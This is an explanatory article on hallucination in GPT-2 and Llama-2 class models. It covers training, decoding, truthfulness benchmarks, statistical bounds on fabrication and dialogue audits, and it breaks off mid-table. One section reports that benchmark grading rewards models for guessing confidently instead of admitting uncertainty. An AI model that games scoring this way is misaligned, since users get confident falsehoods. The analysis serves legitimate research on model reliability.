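# Hallucination in GPT-2 and Llama-2 class language models: causes, reduction by training, and transfer between model families

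## The two model classes and how fabricated statements are counted

GPT-2 and Llama-2 are language models, neural networks trained to predict text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Meta released Llama-2 in 2023. Both companies published the weights (the numbers adjusted during training), so anyone can run the models, train them further or examine their internals. Both models produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucination or fabrication. Much of the research on the causes of hallucination, and on how well further training reduces it, used these two models or close relatives.

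### GPT-2 and Llama-2

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described GPT-2 in four sizes, from 12 layers to 48. OpenAI released the weights in stages while it studied the risk of misuse. It released the model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in February 2019, the 355 million model in May and the 774 million model in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. The paper lists the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" in later studies are the same model.

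For training text, the team collected about 8 million documents from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes). They then removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. Anyone who checks GPT-2's output against Wikipedia is therefore using a source that the team excluded from its training data.

Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023 under a licence that permits commercial use, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained four sizes and released three. They held back the 34-billion-parameter model because they had lacked the time to red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it produce unsafe outputs. Each released size comes in a base version and a dialogue version, Llama 2-Chat.

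| | GPT-2 | Llama-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | February to November 2019 | July 2023 |
| Parameters | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 7B, 13B, 70B |
| Training text | about 8 million web pages (40 GB) | 2 trillion tokens of public online text |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | about 32,000 tokens |
| Further training by the developer | none | two more stages, for Llama 2-Chat only |

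GPT-2 and Llama-2 are both transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws on information from earlier positions. Llama-2 rescales values between layers more simply (RMSNorm), and it uses a gated activation function (SwiGLU) and rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its vectors. In the 34B and 70B models, groups of attention heads also share some of their computations to save memory. None of these changes was meant to reduce fabrication, but Touvron and colleagues also gave extra weight to the most factual sources in the training data, with the stated aim to "increase knowledge and dampen hallucinations".

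Neither model is a sensible choice today for someone who just wants correct answers. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which tested popular open models, used Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. Researchers still use GPT-2 and Llama-2 partly because their weights are available, unlike those of most commercial models. An experimenter needs the weights to train a model on chosen facts or to trace one fact through its layers. GPT-2 is also small enough to train again from scratch on modest hardware, and Touvron and colleagues documented Llama-2's fine-tuning in detail so that others could reproduce it. New studies can also compare their results with years of earlier work on the same weights. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of text classification, still covered Llama-2 alongside Llama-3. However, a finding on a model from 2019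 or 2023 may not hold for a current one.

### Next-token prediction and sampling

Both models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text $x$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

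Training adjusts the weights to give the training texts high probability. This favors true statements only to the extent that those texts are true and contain the relevant facts.

Suppose that a (fictional) chemist, Marta Zielińska, comes from the Polish city of Radom, and that no training text mentions this. The prompt is "The birthplace of the Polish chemist Marta Zielińska is". The training data do contain many sentences of this shape, and big cities fill the gap in most of them. The network might then give Warsaw 40%, Kraków 25%, Łódź 15%, Poznań 10% and Radom 2%, with the last 8% spread thinly over other towns. (The numbers are made up, and each town counts as one token for simplicity.)

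A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the output is "Warsaw" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities and gives a false town 98 times in 100. Most systems also have a temperature setting, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$, Warsaw rises to about 63% and Radom falls below 0.2%, which makes the output more consistent but no more accurate.

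A model may reasonably assign a 40% probability to Warsaw as a Polish chemist's birthplace, but the sentence it generates states Warsaw as fact, without the uncertainty. The model is not much more reliable when a birthplace appears exactly once in its training data. The share of such facts, called the singleton rate, is central to statistical theories of fabrication.

GPT-2's real answers contain errors of this kind. Radford and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and listed the 30 answers it gave the highest probability. Eight were wrong. The model answered that California is the largest US state by land mass, with a probability of 59.2% (the answer is Alaska), and that Janet Yellen, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is the official who appoints the chair, with a probability of 51.5%. Radford and colleagues nonetheless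 described the probabilities as well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often the answers were right. A reasonably well-calibrated model can still produce many false statements if the decoding rule requires an answer to every question.

### Stages of training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token. GPT-2 as OpenAI released it and plain Llama-2 are both base models. Llama 2-Chat went through two further stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training on example prompts paired with target responses. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting these examples after 27,540. The second was preference training, for which annotators made more than a million comparisons, each time choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. The team used these choices to train reward models, which score responses, and then used reinforcement learning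 to move the chat model towards high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative that later studies often use, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

The annotators judged helpfulness and safety but were not asked to verify every claim, so a well-written false answer could win a comparison if the annotator missed the error. A reward model might also favour hallucinated answers if its knowledge differed from the chat model's, so Touvron and colleagues started each reward model from a version of the chat model.

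### Two meanings of hallucination

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, note that "hallucination" in older research on summarization and translation usually meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text. General-purpose chat models often have no source text, and most research now concerns statements that conflict with facts about the world. Both meanings are still in use, and the same sentence can count as a hallucination under one but not the other.

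In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), the reference text names the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model's answer adds that Jane Austen "completed the manuscript in 1797", a date the reference does not give. The added claim is a hallucination if the term means a claim unsupported by the supplied text, but not if it means a claim that is false about the world, since Austen did finish a first draft in that year. Conversely, if a newspaper article misprints a date and a model copies the misprint into its summary, the summary is faithful to the article but false about the world.

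Claims that nobody can check are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues count them all as conflicting with fact to keep the definition usable, but they acknowledge that others disagree and that something like a proposed research idea is hardly a falsehood. Whether a study counts such claims as hallucinations affects the rate it reports.

### Short answers and TruthfulQA

The simplest way to count fabricated statements is to ask a model factual questions and compare each answer with a reference. In 2019, the largest GPT-2 got 4.1% of Natural Questions right under exact match, which requires the answer to be the same string as the reference after minor clean-up. This test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it is a weak measure of fabrication because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both count as misses. The other 95.9% of answers were therefore not necessarily fabricated.

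Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and target "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model (GPT-2's successor) answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The team tested questions on that model, dropped those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test before including them.

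An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would therefore score 100%, so Lin and colleagues rate informativeness separately. Their human participant gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers both true and informative 87% of the time. The best model of 2021, a GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58% and 21% on the same measures. People graded the answers. The team also trained a GPT-3 model as an automatic judge, which agreed with the human verdicts on 90 to 96% of answers from models outside its training set. A multiple-choice version of the test measures how much probability a model puts on the true reference answers relative to the false ones.

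"TruthfulQA score" can therefore mean several things. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models in a family, including GPT-2, were generally less truthful. Two years later, Touvron and colleagues reported that scores for the Llama-2 base models rose with size, from 33.3% at 7B to 50.2% at 70B. But those percentages count only answers that are both truthful and informative, and Lin and colleagues had already found that larger models were more informative, so the scoring may explain some of the apparent reversal. Because the questions were written to elicit common misconceptions, neither study's scores estimate how often a model invents facts such as a person's birthplace.

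### FActScore

Longer texts mix true and false claims, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, deal with this by splitting a text into separate claims, each with one piece of information, and checking every claim against a reference source. In their experiments the texts are biographies and the source is Wikipedia. For a response $y$ the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

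A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it responds to.

The following biography contains seven claims: "Marie Curie, a physicist and chemist, came from Kraków and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She died in Paris in 1934."

| Claim | Supported? |
| --- | --- |
| Curie was a physicist | yes |
| Curie was a chemist | yes |
| Curie came from Kraków | no (Warsaw) |
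| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics | yes |
| The prize came in 1903 | yes |
| Curie died in Paris | no (a sanatorium in the French Alps) |
| Curie died in 1934 | yes |

Five supported claims out of seven give a score of 71%. "Marie Curie was a scientist. Her work won wide recognition." makes two claims, both supported, and scores 100%. It scores higher even though a reader learns far less from it, because FActScore measures precision (how much of what the text asserts has support) and not recall (how much of what matters the text covers).

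FActScore also doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. In Min and colleagues' hand-checked data, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3% on the rest. If each refusal counted as zero, its score would be 50.0%. Models with similar scores can also write very different amounts. Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on the first Llama, scored about the same at equal size, but at 13 billion parameters Vicuna made about 51 claims per biography and Alpaca about 17. Vicuna's biographies therefore contained about three times as many true claims and three times as many false ones. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. If a paper omits these figures, its claim that a training method raises FActScore deserves suspicion.

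A model's FActScore also depends on the judge. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so most studies use one language model to split the text into claims and another to mark each claim against passages from Wikipedia. Lage and Ostermann compared three such set-ups on the same stored outputs. ChatGPT's biographies scored 71.6%, 60.4% or 46.5%, depending on which models did the splitting and marking. The ranking of the ten models they scored barely changed (GPT-4 and ChatGPT swapped the top two places under one set-up), and correlations with the original scores were above 0.99. FActScore is therefore decent evidence that one model beats another when the same judge scores both. If one paper reports 60% and another reports 50% using a different judge, the scores don't show which model fabricates more.

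## Statistical arguments for why trained models fabricate

A model can copy falsehoods from its training text, but it would still fabricate if the text had none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, even with error-free training text, a base model that predicts text well will state falsehoods about some kinds of fact at a rate close to the singleton rate. In 2025, Kalai and Vempala extended the result with two researchers at OpenAI and added an argument about why later training leaves so much fabrication in place. In this work, fabrication means stating something false about the world.

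### The Kalai-Vempala bound

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Birthdays are similar. That 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors there. Kalai and Vempala call any plausible statement of the arbitrary kind a "factoid", whether it is true or false, and they assume the following:

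- The training set is $n$ documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution, with at most one factoid in each. The model writes without a prompt.
- Every factoid in the training set is true.
- False factoids far outnumber true ones.
- Nothing in the training set makes one unseen factoid likelier to be true than another. (A weaker version of the theorem allows some variation.)

The bound also depends on calibration, which here concerns everything the model writes, not only its answers to questions. A model is calibrated if, when all factoids are grouped by the probability with which the model generates them, the average frequency of the factoids in each group in real text equals that probability. This requirement is weak, since a model that generates every factoid equally often, true or false, also meets it. Miscalibration measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a model is from meeting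 it.

Let $R$ be the ratio of true factoids to false ones (or an upper limit on it), and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3R}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

The singleton rate, the share of statements that occur exactly once, is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new. The idea was Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that someone has collected $n$ statements and takes one out. If it occurred only once, it is missing from the rest, so it would have counted as new. Repeating this for every statement gives the singleton rate. The estimate's error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the distribution.

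Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. Then about 20% of the facts in fresh text will be missing from the training set, and a calibrated model must give unseen factoids about 20% of its output probability. (Some of this probability can shift to seen facts in the same group, but Kalai and Vempala prove that the shift is small.) The model cannot tell which unseen factoids are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

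This lower bound cannot be raised much without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that memorizes the training facts and produces random unseen factoids at the singleton rate. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its fabrication rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

The minimum rate at which a calibrated model fabricates depends on the kind of fact. If half of all lunch posts occur only once in the training data, the model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. The minimum should be lower for references to articles, because even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. Yet models were notorious for inventing references in 2023. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

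### Ten thousand birthdays

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 2,000/10,000 = 20%, so a well-calibrated base model should fabricate roughly 20% of the birthdays it generates. The denominator is the number of mentions, not people. If the corpus covered 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and 8,000 of them five times each, it would contain 42,000 mentions and the singleton rate would be 4.8%.

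That 20% leaves out the theorem's "small" terms, which are large for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so $R$ is 1/364. At 99% confidence ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the term $3R/\varepsilon$ is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting 0.82 from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the 2023 theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays at that confidence, however large the corpus. The bound is more useful for facts with a huge number of wrong alternatives.

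Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that suits birthdays. It covers models that respond to prompts, and it allows "I don't know" in the training data. The correct answer to each prompt is random and independent of the others. With $N$ training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the following holds with 99% probability:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

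Here $\delta$ is a simpler measure of miscalibration, defined below. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the guarantee depends on the size of the corpus as follows:

| Birthday statements in the corpus | Guaranteed fabrication rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

With 10,000 statements, the term in $\sqrt{N}$ alone is about 0.90, so for a corpus that small, 20% is a sensible expectation but not a proven minimum. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns do show fabrication varying as the theory predicts.

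### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues obtained the birthday result from a more general one, which links writing to judging. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors, drawn uniformly from all the plausible but false statements. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: label a statement valid if the model would generate it with probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

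$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the difference between the model's total probability for all statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misclassifying a statement. The classifier wrongly labels a false statement valid if it is above the threshold. Each such statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, so the mistake adds more than twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

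The other possible mistake is to classify a true statement as false because its probability is below the threshold. Suppose that such statements make up 20% of the training distribution, and therefore 10% of the test, since only half of the test items are valid. If $\delta$ is zero, 20% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only $|V|$ true statements and each of those below the threshold has probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest is false, so a 10% classification error implies a generation error of nearly 20%.

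A model can memorize the birthdays it has seen and classify them perfectly, but it can classify unseen ones correctly at most half the time. If unseen birthdays make up 20% of the distribution, the classification error is 10% and the minimum fabrication rate is again about 20%.

After training, $\delta$ should be small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the training loss as all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together. If the slope is not zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This argument applies to any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment, whether or not it is a transformer or writes one token at a time.

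### Models too weak to fit the pattern

A classifier can also fail because it cannot represent a pattern, even when the training data contain that pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. In their example, "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so a trigram model must make the same predictions for both. If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

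In general, let opt be the lowest classification error that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. The generation error is at least $2 \times \text{opt}$, minus the same correction terms as before. A larger network can usually represent whatever a smaller one of the same design can, so this lower bound should be highest for small models such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It may also explain some of GPT-2's odder mistakes, such as answering "California" when asked for the largest US state. The correct answer, Alaska, appears often enough on web pages that the singleton rate can hardly explain this error.

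Large models can also fit a task poorly. The 600-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials in 2025 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training text, and take the result as evidence that V3 was a poor model for the task rather than short of data.

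Models also make errors beyond the singleton floor, the minimum error rate implied by facts that appear only once in training. They repeat mistakes in their training text, including the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. They also make errors on prompts unlike anything in training and on problems that no efficient algorithm can solve.

### Grading that rewards guessing

None of this explains why fabrication survives the later stages of training, when developers try to remove it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 40% sure of an answer scores 0.4 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the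 model is.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - (1-p)L$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore make answering worthwhile above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle penalty as 2.)

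| Expected score for answering | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% sure | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 80% sure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

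Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful response may score 3 or 4, while a fair response containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating these penalties in the question, so that a model can adjust its answers to them.

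In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared ordinary answering with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question stated no penalty for errors, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

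The arithmetic is sound, and the experiment supports the proposal for changing benchmarks, but neither shows how much of today's fabrication comes from grading. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Grading can affect fabrication only through developers who choose models and methods by their scores, and none of these papers measures that step.

The argument does not apply to GPT-2, which is a base model. Annotators put more direct pressure on Llama 2-Chat than benchmarks did, since they might prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal. Benchmarks may also have contributed, because "No comment" earned no credit under the TruthfulQA scoring that Touvron and colleagues used.

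### Abstention, fine-tuning and the word "must"

Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper claims that a language model will fabricate if it is calibrated and the facts are arbitrary and often appear only once in its training data. The "must" in the paper's title does not apply to every language model, as Kalai and Vempala themselves point out. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never fabricates, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set.

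The model that always abstains is not subject to the lower bound on the error rate because it is badly miscalibrated. Suppose that 5% of the responses in the training data are "I don't know". The model gives that response a probability of 100%, so $\delta$ is 0.95. Subtracting this from a singleton rate of 20% gives a negative number, so the bound doesn't require any errors. Kalai and colleagues give the less extreme example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

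Fine-tuning can also reduce calibration. The 2023 and 2025 papers both reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. The chart covers only one model choosing among four letters, whereas the 2023 theorem requires calibration on free text. Kalai and colleagues nonetheless expect the pattern to be general, because they think a well-aligned model should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated.

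Miscalibration removes the guarantee of a minimum error rate, but it does not necessarily reduce errors. Under greedy decoding, for example, a model might give Warsaw as the birthplace of every little-known Polish chemist. Its output would no longer match the real distribution of birthplaces, so the bound would not apply, but it would still get most of those birthplaces wrong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that does not occur in the training data. Under the 2023 assumptions that truths are rare and unseen statements are indistinguishable, they prove that almost all of this share is false with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model that spreads its guesses widely gets nearly all of them wrong, and one that concentrates on a single guess is almost certainly wrong too. More training data does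 not help unless the model also innovates less. Fine-tuning therefore helps only if it makes the model assert fewer things it never saw, which is the aim of training a model to abstain.

This result is too harsh on real models, because the framework treats a statement as true only if the source distribution contains it. A correct sum that nobody has written down would count as a fabrication. Das and Srivastava also tested simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked their judges' ratings of fabrication. They say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models.

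To abstain well, a model needs an accurate estimate of its own confidence, so a base model's calibration is useful. Large models do not necessarily abstain better. OpenAI points out that a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with limited ability has to estimate its confidence.

### Applying the theory to a particular model

Computing the floor for Llama-2 on birthdays requires counting how often each birthday appears in the model's training text, in any wording. Meta has not released that text, and OpenAI never released GPT-2's. The computation also requires the model's miscalibration over facts, which Kalai and Vempala describe as computationally intractable to evaluate for many models. The simpler $\delta$ is easier to estimate, but this still requires samples of the training data.

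Even if the floor were known, it would not be enough to predict a benchmark score. The theorems cover errors in unprompted text, or in responses to prompts that follow the training distribution, whereas a benchmark may consist mostly of questions about obscure facts or about well-known ones. The real rate can also be well above the floor if the model fits its training data poorly or the training text contains errors. Other departures from the theorems' assumptions might lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala mention that real documents can contain several facts, which could make a model less likely to fabricate.

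The singleton rate also cannot explain why one model family fabricates more than another pretrained on the same text, because it is a property of the corpus and would be the same for both. Any difference would have to come from how well each model fits the text, how well calibrated it is, or what its developer did after pretraining, all of which must be measured on the models themselves.

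## Audits and benchmark measurements of GPT-2 and Llama-2

Between 2021 and 2024, several groups measured fabrication by checking the output of GPT-2, Llama-2 and similar models. Most tested finished models, which makes it easier to see where errors are common than what causes them.

### Unsupported statements in dialogue

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether chat systems hallucinate because of their training data or because of the models themselves. They examined three English datasets of conversations between crowd workers: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (about films) and TopicalChat. At each turn, a speaker sees a text on the topic, such as a snippet of Wikipedia, and is supposed to use it in the reply.

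Hallucination here means any content that the supplied text does not support, including true facts from memory, opinions, feelings and personal experiences. In one exchange, the text described how science fiction explores the consequences of new inventions, and a human speaker recommended the television series *Fringe*. That reply counts as a hallucination, although it is a sensible recommendation for a science-fiction fan. Opinions and other personal disclosures made up more than half of the hallucinations by human speakers in all three datasets, so the hallucination rates do not measure how often replies were false.

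Two annotators with training in linguistics judged 200 human responses from each dataset, then 200 responses from each of three models fine-tuned on it. The models were GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL. DoHA builds on BART, a different pretrained model, and CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards supported, impersonal replies.

| Responses with unsupported content | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
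| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues write that GPT-2 amplifies "full hallucination" by 19.2% on Wizard of Wikipedia. That figure is the gap in the overall hallucination rate (81.2% for GPT-2 minus 62.0% for humans), which includes responses that the text partly supports. The share of fully unsupported responses was 19.7% for humans and 66.0% for GPT-2, a gap of 46.3 points. Asked about cinematography, for example, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and had practised photography for over 15 years.

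With samples of 200, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 points. GPT-2's excess over the human rate is larger than that on all three datasets, but DoHA's is larger only on TopicalChat, and CTRL's small excesses on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat could be due to chance. The human rate is also less certain than it appears in the table. When four crowd workers labelled 4,000 human responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, they found unsupported content in 74.4%, only 7 points below the linguists' figure for GPT-2. The linguists' labels give a fairer comparison because they cover both human and model responses, although the human responses came from the training portion of each dataset and the model responses from the test portion.

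CTRL's 36.0% is less of a success than it looks, because 42.0% of its responses on Wizard of Wikipedia were "uncooperative", meaning that the text supported them but they failed as conversation. Most of these copied large parts of the text regardless of what the other speaker had said. Only 19.5% of CTRL's responses were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human ones.

Since most of the human responses contained unsupported content, a model that imitates them well should produce it too. This doesn't explain why GPT-2 produced more. Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons, none of which they tested:

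- In training, the model always continues a human-written text, but in use it continues its own words, so early mistakes can lead to others (known as exposure bias).
- The training objective makes the model give high probability to every training response, including bad ones.
- Sampling may pick an unsupported continuation even when the model gives a supported one the highest probability.
- The model may carry over biases from the web text of its pretraining.

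They say they did not investigate root causes. Testing the data's role would require fine-tuning the same model on dialogues without unsupported content. Dziri's group later made this possible with FaithDial, a corrected dataset.

### Model size and TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are true of the world, rather than whether a given text supports them. Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that truthfulness declined with model size. The following table compares the smallest and largest models in three families (GPT-Neo/J is an open imitation of GPT-3). The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of informative answers that were true.

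| Model | True | Informative | Both | True share of informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 117M | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% | 18% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% | 23% |
| GPT-Neo/J 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to imitation: a larger model fits its training text better, and that text contains popular misconceptions. Small models also often gave answers that were true but uninformative, and the table suggests that the decline is partly due to larger models giving fewer of them. The share of such answers fell from 23.0% for the smaller GPT-2 to 8.5% for the larger, which more than accounts for the 6-point drop in truthfulness. The larger model's informative answers were somewhat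 more likely to be right than the smaller model's.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation. In the multiple-choice version, vagueness doesn't raise a model's score, yet the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J still scored 12% below the 125-million-parameter model in its family. Lin and colleagues also turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models in every family did better on these questions. This suggests that the misconceptions, not the form of the questions, made the originals difficult.

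The team's filtering of questions disadvantaged the largest GPT-3. Even on the 380 unfiltered questions, its average truth score was 0.284, below the smallest GPT-3's 0.378. GPT-2's score fell from 0.329 to 0.298 on these questions, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

This trend did not hold for later models. In an addendum on models from 2021 and 2022, Lin and colleagues report that multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes for Anthropic's model, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, the model's scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had, so the training seems to have caused the rise. The scores of the Llama-2 base models also rose with size in 2023, though under stricter scoring.

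Larger models were already doing better on plain facts. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) tested five models trained on the same text, from 126 million parameters (about the size of the smallest GPT-2) to 530 billion. Each model continued short factual statements, and a program measured the share of named entities in the continuation, such as people, places and dates, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This error rate fell from 63.7% for the smallest model to 33.3% for the largest. A true statement can mention a name that the article omits, so the rate measures missing support, but it tracked an expert's fact-checking fairly well (a correlation of −0.77).

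### Sampling and factual-nucleus sampling

Those error rates come from nucleus sampling, also called top-p, a common decoding rule. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, and samples from that set. In the example of the chemist from Radom, a $p$ of 0.9 keeps Warsaw, Kraków, Łódź and Poznań, which together have 90% of the probability. It drops Radom, so the sampled answer is always wrong.

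Lee and colleagues found that greedy decoding gave lower error rates than nucleus sampling at every model size. For the largest model, the rate fell from 33.3% to 20.9%. They argue that randomness does the most harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow the start of a sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" few continuations are true. They therefore designed factual-nucleus sampling, which shrinks the set of candidates as the sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, it uses

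$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the value shrinks and $\omega$ is a minimum. At each full stop the value returns to $p$. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, it is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. The results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| Decoding rule | Entities not in the article | Output supported by Wikipedia | Distinct four-word sequences | Repetition |
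| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
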